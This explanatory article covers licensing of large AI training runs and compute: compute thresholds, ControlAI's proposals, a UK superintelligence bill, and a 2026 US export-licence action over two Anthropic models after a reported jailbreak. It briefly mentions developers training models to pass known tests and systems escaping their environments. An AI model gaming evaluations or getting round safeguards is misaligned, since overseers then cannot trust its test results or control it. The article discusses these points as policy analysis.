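# Licensing large AI training runs and access to advanced compute

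## What is a licence, and what would a licence for AI training or compute cover?

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license arms exports, trade with sanctioned countries and the operation of nuclear reactors, usually with conditions attached. In the past few years, researchers, legislators and some AI developers have proposed licensing the very large computations that produce the most capable AI models, or the specialised chips that carry them out.

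Existing licensing laws make it a criminal offence to give false information to obtain a licence, and a separate offence for a licence holder to break the licence's conditions. Whether these offences could be as effective for AI depends heavily on the rest of the licensing regime.

### The parts of a licensing regime

A licensing regime begins with a ban. *The Export Control Order 2008*, which governs exports of military and dual-use goods from the United Kingdom, bans people from exporting military goods or sending military software or technology abroad electronically. It defines a UK licence as written permission from the Secretary of State for an act that the Order would otherwise prohibit. Exporters do not need a licence to transfer technology that is already in the public domain, or to transfer technology in the course of basic scientific research. A ban on unlicensed AI training would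 also need exceptions, and university laboratories would surely ask for one.

Someone who wants to do something that is forbidden without a licence submits an application describing what they plan to do, and an official grants or refuses it. The UK government's guidance page *Export Control Order 2008* points exporters to advice on how to apply correctly and how to appeal. A licence issued to a particular person is called an individual licence. Officials can also permit a whole class of people at once by issuing a general licence, which anyone who fits its terms can use, in some cases after registering.

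The permission usually comes with licence conditions, which the holder must meet. The state can also keep a lot of control after granting it. Under export rules published by the Isle of Man Government (2017), for example, a condition may require the holder to do something, or refrain from something, before or after the export. The licence may expire on a set date, and the island's Treasury may vary, suspend or revoke it at any time by serving a notice on the holder. A licence for AI training might similarly require the holder to keep records of a training run, or guard the finished model against theft, for years after the run ends.

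While a licence is in force, someone has to monitor what the holder is doing. Exporters of dual-use goods must keep detailed records, and physical goods pass through customs. Monitoring is the hardest part of this regime to apply to AI training, because a training run doesn't pass through customs.

The two licence offences in *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) apply only to people who seek a licence or purport to act under one. The first covers false information given to obtain a licence, and the second covers breaches of a licence's conditions. Suppose that a fictional AI developer, Larkfield, plans a large training run in a country that has enacted both offences for AI but has never banned unlicensed training. Larkfield commits an offence if it lies in its application or later breaks a condition of its licence. If it never applies, it commits neither offence and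 may train what it likes. Its lawyers would therefore advise it not to apply, and only companies that sought licences would risk prosecution.

Cancelling the licence would not help either. Under *The Export Control Order 2008*, a licence obtained by a false statement is void from the time it was granted, so an arms exporter who relied on one has exported without a licence and broken the underlying prohibition. Larkfield's country has no such prohibition, so Larkfield would be back where it stood before it applied. The offences might still have some force if the licence gave developers something they wanted, such as access to a state-owned supercomputer, but a company that could do without it would remain outside the regime.

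A ban of this sort is now before the UK Parliament, though as a private member's bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the bill, which Alex Sobel MP introduced in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that has also proposed a scheme of three licences, drafted it. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying and operating artificial superintelligence and would restrict its "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building it. It defines superintelligence by capability, as a system able to cause serious damage to UK security because it can neutralise or circumvent the relevant human authorities. Nobody can apply that test to a system that does not exist yet, but a developer must know before starting a training run whether it needs permission. Most drafters who want a threshold that developers can check beforehand have used the amount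 of computation.

### Registration, reporting and product approval

People often use "licensing" for duties much weaker than having to get permission. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes a licensing system as one in which developers register with a government body, which then requires certain practices of them. If the official never replies, an applicant for a licence has to keep waiting, but a company that only has to register can proceed once it has sent in its details, because the official has no power to refuse it.

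Reporting resembles registration in this respect, except that the company describes an activity as well as itself. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains that, under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations of training. The developer then has further legal duties, including model evaluations and security measures, but it does not need anyone's permission to begin training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists three instruments built around such a threshold: the EU Act, a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and a non-statutory UK code. None of the three required permission for a training run.

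A single bill can require registration for some models and a licence for others. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a US proposal discussed in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, would have required developers of smaller models to pre-register and run benchmark tests. Developers of larger models would have had to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment.

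Unlike all of these, product approval applies to a finished product. A medicines regulator examines a drug, and an AI regulator doing the same would examine a finished model before its release. By then, the developer has already paid to train the model, and someone could steal it. Smith considers an intermediate design in which a developer needs a licence only to deploy a model, but gets one only by showing that it trained the model safely. This would give developers a reason to behave well during training, but it wouldn't affect a developer that never meant to release its model.

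### How to measure a training run

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which start as random values. During a training run, chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the parameters step by step until the model performs well. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations (strictly, floating-point operations) in the whole run, and FLOP/s is the number that a chip, or a building full of chips, can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would be its speed.

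Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a small example. One Nvidia A100 chip has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so in a week it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. That holds only if it never slows down. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so an estimate needs a further term, utilisation, the share of top speed that the chips achieve on average. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the resulting formula:

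**total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed in FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds**

If Larkfield has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s (roughly that of Nvidia's H100), and uses them at 40% of that speed, they perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP then takes 3.75 million seconds, or about 43 days. Companies have already carried out runs of this size. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. At $1.80 an hour per chip, a rent that Heim and Koessler called rather optimistic, Larkfield's run would cost about $37 million in chip time.

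Larkfield passes 10^25 FLOP halfway through the fifteenth day, and nothing visible from outside the building changes. If the law required a licence above 10^25 FLOP, continuing without one would become unlawful at that point, even though the same chips would be doing the same work.

Utilisation is the hardest part of the calculation to verify. An inspector can count chips, look up their peak speed and check the dates, but utilisation comes from the developer's own measurements. In *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report that applies the EU formula to its own models, utilisation estimates range from about 0.35 in one stage of training to about 0.85 in another. Using those two figures for Larkfield's 43 days gives a total of 2.6 × 10^25 or 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That spread is much wider than the 30% margin of error the EU accepts for estimates.

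The total can also be estimated without the hardware figures. For large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in every step, the Commission accepts an estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the fragments of text on which the model trains). A model with 400 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion tokens comes to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If Larkfield gave a licensing authority both the hardware and the model figures, and the two totals differed widely, officials would have grounds to ask why.

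### Why regulators use compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or of operations per second (FLOP/s), above which a legal duty applies. Larger training runs generally produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it because it has to plan for the chips. Compute providers, which rent out computing hardware, can check how much compute was used without seeing the model. The cost of large runs keeps small firms and most academics below the threshold.

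Heim and Koessler defend a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that identifies models for closer scrutiny. Evaluations of those models should then determine the precautions. They add that a crude measure should trigger only less burdensome and less definitive requirements. A licence requirement is burdensome and fairly definitive, so their argument gives some reason against basing one on the threshold. A licence could still fit their argument if the threshold determined only who must apply, and officials decided each application on better evidence.

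Compute thresholds have well-known weaknesses. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Ansari, drawing on earlier work, lists four ways to stay under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components, expanding an existing model, and using more computation when the model answers questions. The last requires no additional training. Some specialised biology and chemistry models are also dangerous at a size far below any threshold meant for general-purpose models.

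A threshold in FLOP/s applies to a site, whatever anyone runs there. At 10^17 FLOP/s of peak speed it would cover any site with about 100 of Larkfield's chips. Larkfield's own cluster is 200 times as large. At 40% utilisation, a single site needs the following times to complete runs of different sizes:

| Chips at the site | Peak speed | 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
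| 100 | 10^17 FLOP/s | 7.9 years | 24 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 289 days | 2.4 years | 7.9 years |
| 20,000 | 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 14.5 days | 43 days | 145 days |

A site with 100 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so with today's methods it is more or less harmless. There are two reasons to set the limit that low anyway. The first is that algorithms might improve quickly. If they improved 60-fold in a year, a model equal to Larkfield's would take 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which 100 chips could manage in 145 days. With a threefold improvement, the low estimate, they would still need eight years, so the argument depends on a rate that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The second reason is that small sites can work together over the internet. In the simulations for *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 625 installations, each too small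 to be monitored under a published proposal, together reached the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. The drawback of the low limit is that officials would have to license a great many organisations with no prospect of training anything dangerous.

### The run, the hardware and the finished model

Smith divides making an advanced model into hardware set-up, training and deployment, and a licence could cover any of these stages. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, OpenAI would apply for another to train a model in it, and OpenAI would need a third before offering the model to customers.

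A licence for the run would cover one computation by one developer and end when the run did. Larkfield would state how many FLOP it planned to use, where, and with what security. The conditions could cap the total FLOP and require tests for dangerous capabilities at intervals during the run.

A hardware licence is a standing permission to hold computing capacity, measured in FLOP/s, and its holder may be a company that rents out chips and trains no models itself. If Larkfield rents its 20,000 chips from a compute provider, the provider holds the licence and can report only what it knows about Larkfield. If Larkfield lies to the provider, that does not count as lying to the government to obtain a licence unless the law is drafted to say so.

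Under a licence for use, officials control who may access the finished model and on what terms. Governments already have some power of this kind. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and resumed on 1 July. A developer can cut off access in this way while it serves the model from computers it controls. Once it has published the parameters for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models, revoking the licence can't recover the copies people have already downloaded.

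Smith argues for requirements at all three stages, mainly because rules on deployment alone would come too late for a model stolen during training. He leaves open whether there should be one licence or several, a choice that matters a good deal for the licence offences. If a single licence covered the model's whole life, a false statement about the training run could void everything that followed from it, including the right to sell the model, whereas it might not if the licences were separate. The Export Control Order voids only a licence granted in connection with the application that contained the false statement. If a legislature copied that wording for AI, Larkfield could lose its training licence for lying and still hold a valid licence to sell the model.

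## Who has proposed or imposed licences for frontier AI?

Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some AI companies have proposed licences for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Developers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom can still train such models without a licence. The US Commerce Department probably came closest to imposing a licensing regime in June 2026, when it told one company, Anthropic, to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two finished models.

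### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. That September, the subcommittee's leading members, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Licence holders would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents.

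*Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Markus Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023, was more cautious. It treated licensing as one possible way to enforce safety standards, and warned that licensing the models of that year might burden developers more than the risk justified.

Congress enacted none of these proposals, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Neither Altman nor the two senators had offered a number that a developer could check before training. Most later proposals include one, in the form of a compute threshold.

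### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI proposed its licensing scheme in 2025. It wanted to turn the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced models, into an independent regulator. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three licences that it would issue:

| Licence | Who would need it | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
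| Training licence | Developers planning a run above 10^25 FLOP | Present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Compute licence | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s | Track their hardware, and check who their customers are |
| Application licence | Developers building applications on a licensed model | Keep any modifications within the safety rules |

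Larkfield, the fictional developer with 20,000 chips and a planned run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would need a training licence, and its data centre's operator would need a compute licence. If a hospital then built an appointment assistant on Larkfield's model, the hospital's software supplier would need an application licence. The regulator would grant that licence automatically because the assistant added no significant capability.

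Automatic approval saves the regulator from reviewing large numbers of applications for harmless products, but it also means that nobody examines an application before the licence is granted. A supplier that had made the model much better at breaking into computer systems could claim that it had changed nothing important and receive its licence at once. Making it an offence to give false information would therefore matter more here than for the training licence, where officials would read the plans before deciding. ControlAI's proposal doesn't specify any offences, so a legislature would have to add this one.

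Alongside the licences, the scheme would prohibit certain capabilities, even in models below the thresholds. Developers could not build systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, or systems for which they cannot make a robust safety case, meaning a structured argument that the system is safe. Systems would not be allowed to escape their designated environments or to "improve or develop other AI systems". Read literally, this last prohibition would cover an engineer's use of a coding assistant to write training software, so the regulator would have to decide how much help from an AI system to allow.

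An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a developer to shut down a model. The board could lower a threshold as algorithms improved, without waiting for Parliament. But a developer could start planning a run that needed no licence and find that it needed one by the time the chips arrived.

### Thresholds in the treaty proposals

Several groups have suggested similar limits for an international treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to check compliance with them. Four specify compute thresholds. They come from Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aaron Scher and colleagues, Andrea Miotti (ControlAI's founder) and colleagues, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. All four would ban training above an upper limit, and three would also require developers to get a licence or accept monitoring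 above a lower limit.

| Proposal | Regulated above | Banned above | Sites regulated above | Sites banned above | Larkfield's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | Banned |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100 chips (monitoring) | – | Banned |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (licence) | 10^19 FLOP/s | Run could get a licence, site could not |
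| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (licence) | 10^20 FLOP/s | Could get a licence |

The last column shows how the limits would apply to Larkfield's run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a site with a peak speed of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Only Aguirre's scheme would let the plan go ahead unchanged. Under Miotti and colleagues' limits, the run is small enough for a licence, but the site's peak speed is twice the maximum. Larkfield could reapply with half its chips, but the run would then take about 87 days instead of 43.

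The limit on sites also makes the limit on runs less important. A site at Miotti and colleagues' maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s, working at 40% of its peak speed, would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while a site at Aguirre's maximum would need about 289 days. Under the first scheme, a single lawful site could therefore hardly break the ban on the largest runs, even if its owner lied about what it was training. A site under Aguirre's scheme could complete a banned run within a year, so officials would need to know what its chips were doing.

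Scher and colleagues set much lower thresholds because they want to halt progress towards superintelligence and worry that better algorithms will make small runs dangerous. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. Koopmanschap and Barten classify this regime as monitoring, but they also list approval before training among its measures, which is effectively a licensing requirement.

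Low thresholds are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more by their cooling equipment. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. ControlAI's compute licence begins at roughly that size, so near the threshold the regulator would depend on owners applying voluntarily or on records of who had bought the chips.

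### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI left all three licences out of the legislation it drafted for the UK in 2026. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the bill as a first step towards an international agreement, and says that the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law.

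The full text of the bill, which ControlAI published in May as *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, agrees with the September accounts on its main parts. The wording differs slightly in at least one place. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* and Mondaq both quote a definition of superintelligence that depends on a system's "capability" to neutralise the authorities, while the May draft uses "capabilities". The change seems to make no substantive difference.

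The May draft would make it an offence to develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development, whether intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. It would also be an offence to deploy or operate one, or to pursue a "precursor accelerant", a goal that would make superintelligence significantly easier to build. The draft names one such goal, automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of improving AI without a person approving each main stage in advance.

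The ban on facilitating superintelligence would also apply to work on AI far less capable than superintelligence. It would cover any activity designed to meaningfully improve a "precursor skill". The draft lists breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human control.

Suppose Larkfield wants to train an agent that breaks into its customers' networks, with their consent, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The same agent could break in without consent, so Larkfield would be trying to improve a precursor skill. Under the draft, neither good intentions nor following a voluntary code is a defence. A licensing law would let Larkfield describe the project to an official and ask for permission subject to conditions, but the draft provides no official to ask.

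For an ordinary training run, the recklessness test would matter more. General-purpose models often get better at hacking as they get better at programming, even if nobody intends it. If that happened in Larkfield's run, a court would have to presume under the draft that there had been a substantial risk. The prosecution would still have to show that Larkfield failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person with its expertise would have stopped.

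Larkfield's best protection would be to follow the precautions that the draft requires the Home Secretary to prescribe. These must include filtering training data and avoiding rewards for behaviour that builds precursor skills. Ignoring a relevant precaution would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. Following all of them would help but wouldn't guarantee an acquittal, because a court would also have to consider what further care Larkfield had taken.

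The precautions resemble licence conditions, but they would bind everyone who develops AI systems, with burdens that rise with the risk. A licensing authority can adjust a condition for one company's data centre, whereas the Home Secretary would have to write rules that suited everyone, publish the evidence for them, and review that evidence at least every six months. This would make the rules harder to relax for a favoured company, and probably slower to write.

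The bill relies on monitoring to find offenders. Designated compute providers would have to keep a register of their customers, and inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and demand access to an AI system. Inspectors could also test a model while its developer was forbidden to watch or keep the results. This power is sensible because a developer that knows the test questions can train its next model to pass them.

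The Home Secretary could also order work to stop. To issue a suspension notice, the Home Secretary would have to reasonably believe that someone had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the work posed a real risk of contributing to a superintelligence. An emergency direction, which would not require a breach, could stop work for up to six months if a model's precursor skills were approaching a dangerous level. The Home Secretary could renew it after explaining the reasons to Parliament.

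A developer that needs a licence must wait for an official's approval before it starts training. Under the draft, Larkfield could begin its 43-day run at once, and an official would have to spot a problem and serve a notice before the run ended. If the official spotted the problem on day 50, it would be too late to stop the training, but the Home Secretary could still order Larkfield to stop using the finished parameters.

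Because the bill has no licences, it also lacks the two licence offences. Its false-information offence instead covers what people tell the government under the monitoring and precaution rules. The fictional country in which Larkfield escaped regulation had licence offences but lacked the bans that the bill contains.

The May text needs some redrafting because its penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to clause 13(7), which is about reviewing a risk assessment, when the offence is in clause 13(9). The bill also has a territorial limit that redrafting could not remove. It applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK, or where someone directs it from elsewhere. Larkfield could move its whole project to another country, which is one reason the bill would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

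### What the UK government and MPs want

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government said it would not support it. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers said a ban was not the "right approach" but left open narrower action against risks to national security. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back it.

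The bill has been introduced, and the Commons has scheduled its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November 2026. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes this one as unlikely to progress much further.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since asked for powers somewhat closer to licensing. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator that can pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend a service. The regulator would be separate from AISI, which would supply technical evidence. ControlAI had wanted AISI to fill both roles.

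Under a power to delay deployment, a developer may release its model unless the regulator steps in, whereas a licence would require permission first. But the committee also listed the lack of mandatory safety assessments before deployment as a weakness of current law. If Parliament required the regulator to approve an assessment before release, models would need product approval, as medicines do. Even then, the regulator could pause a training run only after it had started.

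Burnham's own plans are weaker. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he put four safeguards to MPs on 30 November 2026: human control over AI systems, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and benefits for the public. He hopes governments will agree on them at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. None of the four requires a developer to get permission before training.

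### The US licence requirement of June 2026

The Trump administration opposes licensing even more firmly, at least in principle. Its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Yet on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

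The Commerce Department imposed the requirement through an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, explains that the letter covered Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed it. Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including to a foreign person anywhere in the world, even its own foreign employees in the United States.

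Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against dangerous uses, and had offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, to a much smaller group. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found one in Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. The officials feared that attackers could use the jailbreak to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

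According to the National Law Review, Anthropic objected that the problem was narrow and that the government had sent no detailed written support for its position. Anthropic also said that the same jailbreak worked on models already on the market for months. If so, the jailbreak alone can't explain why the department restricted only the newest ones. A more capable model can do more harm once someone gets past its safeguards, which would be a reasonable ground for treating it differently. But a company can't properly fix a problem or challenge a decision if it has to guess at the reasons.

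Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans, so a requirement aimed at foreigners temporarily stopped all use of them. It said that it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. This is plausible because much of the access was indirect. For example, an American firm might have built Fable 5 into an internal tool that a Canadian employee used, and Anthropic would have seen only the firm's requests.

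Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. The letter exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, even though that version has more safeguards. The News International reported that access to both models resumed on 1 July.

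### The legal grounds for the letter

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate rule lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

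The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, including software or another technology. The plans for a jet engine clearly fit, since nobody can build the engine without them. It is harder to say what Fable 5 is necessary for. It might help someone write an exploit, but people wrote exploits before it existed, and the letter did not identify which controlled items the model was needed to make or use. A January 2025 rule did extend export controls to model weights, the parameters that make up a model, but the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it.

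The military-intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, but the department applied it to every foreign person, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that. The firm accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That concern supports a licence requirement for users in China or Russia much better than one for a Canadian at a law firm.

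It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer sends and receives text, while the parameters stay on servers in the United States. The department's export control bureau issued three advisory opinions on remote access to cloud software, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The industry relied on them for the view that such access is not an export unless the technology or source code also moves. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now, although legislators sometimes pass laws to settle doubt about a power that already exists.

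In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked the court to set the directive aside, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

The case also matters for the licence offences, which need a valid underlying prohibition. If remote access is not an export, Anthropic never needed a licence to provide it. A government that wanted to license training could avoid the problem with a statute that prohibits training above a stated threshold. Relying on export law would be unwise, because a company that trains a model in its own country and keeps it there may not export anything.

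### What the episode can show about training licences

The episode shows that a government can act very quickly when it already has a licensing office and an apparent legal power. Anthropic withdrew the models on the day of the letter, though no legislature had voted and the department had not published a general rule. This speed is valuable when a danger is urgent, and the UK bill's emergency directions would serve the same purpose.

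The process was fast, but it also gave Lutnick a great deal of discretion. He decided which organisations would regain access to Mythos 5, and the public explanation was that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Other developers could not work out from this what safeguards their own models would need. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a control that describes those features and applies to every developer. A training licence would need such criteria even more, because a company has to order chips and hire engineers long before a run starts, and it can't sensibly do so if permission depends on one official's judgement at the time.

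Discretion can also influence companies that have received no letter. On 26 June, another developer announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, and give it the partners' names. The developer called this a short-term step towards wider release. The request may have been friendly, but a company that had just seen Anthropic lose its two newest models for two weeks had good reason to agree.

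The episode is much less informative about how to check that a licence holder is complying. The models were finished and ran on computers Anthropic controlled, so anyone with an account could try to use Fable 5 and see whether the company had obeyed. Users can't check a training run this way. If the department had told Anthropic to stop training a successor, officials would have needed inspectors, records or equipment in the data centre to know whether training had stopped.

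The letter came closest to restricting training through its limits on Anthropic's foreign staff. For two weeks the company needed a licence to let its foreign employees use either model, and Mayer Brown notes that a broad reading could cover foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems. A department that took that view could delay a laboratory's research by controlling who may work on it. But this would be a strange way to limit dangerous training runs, because a company with an entirely American team could carry on.

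The second letter did not test the licence offences either, because it exempted the trusted partners from needing a licence, which left no licence conditions to break. The department could instead have licensed Anthropic to serve those partners, on condition that it kept certain safeguards running and reported any new jailbreak. That would have shown whether officials could write conditions for an AI company and find out when it broke them.

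### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have since proposed much stricter measures, though mostly without licences. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard, the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on advanced systems until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Casar's version covers any system trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, and the head of the department would adjust the figure each year.

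Counting integer operations closes a gap in most definitions based on FLOP, which let a developer do some of the arithmetic in whole numbers and claim to be under the threshold. The annual adjustment accounts for better algorithms, which ControlAI's board was also meant to do. Larkfield's run would be three times the initial limit, so however good its safety plans were, Larkfield would have to wait until the department was ready.

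Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill of its own, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, but developers would not need permission in advance.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is not yet clear what Congress will do about AI. The Sanders and Casar bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump could veto any bill that passes.

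## When is false information in a licence application an offence?

A developer applies for a training licence before the model exists. Officials can inspect the data centre and the developer's earlier models, but they must rely on the developer for most of what they know about the planned training run. A licensing law therefore needs to discourage applicants from lying, as the false-information offence does in export and sanctions law.

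The offence works well for false statements about things that already exist, such as chips. It is much less effective when a developer predicts what its model will be able to do, which is probably what officials would most want to know.

### What the prosecution must prove

Regulation 68 of *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly provide information that is "false in a material respect" in order to obtain a licence for trade that the sanctions otherwise forbid. Article 37 of *The Export Control Order 2008* creates much the same offence for exporters. Under both, the offence is complete once the person has given the information, whether or not an official believed it or the application succeeded.

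The words "for the purpose of obtaining" a licence may not cover a lie told to avoid needing one. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a country that requires a licence above 10^25. It tells officials that it plans only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and asks them to confirm that it needs no licence. It will break the ban on unlicensed training when the run passes 10^25 FLOP, but the lie itself is arguably no offence. An AI statute should also cover false statements made to show that a run needs no licence.

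Regulation 68 covers people who lie to get a licence for somebody else. If Larkfield's chip supplier knowingly understated its deliveries to help the application, the supplier would commit the offence even if Larkfield believed the figure.

Regulation 68 also covers a document that "is not what it purports to be", even if every number in it is correct. An example would be a test report that Larkfield wrote itself and issued under an independent laboratory's name. The prosecution wouldn't need to prove that the false attribution was material. Article 37 has no equivalent, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the laboratory's name was a material falsehood, which shouldn't be difficult.

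Neither law defines "material", but the word presumably excludes errors that could not affect the decision. If Larkfield declares 20,000 chips but has 20,012, its 43-day run will finish about 37 minutes early, which is too small a difference to matter to officials. If it declares 20,000 but has 30,000, it could finish in 29 days, or reach 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the original 43. An error of that size would matter to officials deciding how often to inspect the site.

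The last element is the applicant's state of mind. Neither law defines recklessness, which in English criminal law generally means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. A manager who declares 20,000 chips, knowing that nobody has counted them since a large delivery, may well be reckless, but one who relies on a careful count that turns out to be wrong is not.

A legislature could choose a stricter test, such as the reasonable-person test in ControlAI's draft bill. If that test applied to licence applications, a developer could not defend itself by saying it had never considered whether its figures were right.

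Officials' conduct can also ruin a prosecution. In the late 1980s Matrix Churchill, an English machine tool manufacturer, obtained licences for exports to Iraq by stating that the tools had a civil use. Customs came to believe that the tools were for making shell fuses and rocket parts, and charged three directors with export offences. *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (HM Customs & Excise, 1996), the prosecutor's own account, describes the trial's collapse in November 1992. Alan Clark, a former minister, had accepted in cross-examination that manufacturers might have inferred from a 1988 meeting with him that they didn't need to state the true use. *Emergency Reform* (Harwood, 1997) records that the inquiry that followed recommended a comprehensive review of export licensing.

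A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country could easily make the same mistake. If a minister had hinted to Larkfield that alarming forecasts would slow its application, it would be hard to convict Larkfield for giving a reassuring one. Officials should put their questions in writing, and ministers should not try to influence the answers.

### Misleading statements and concealment

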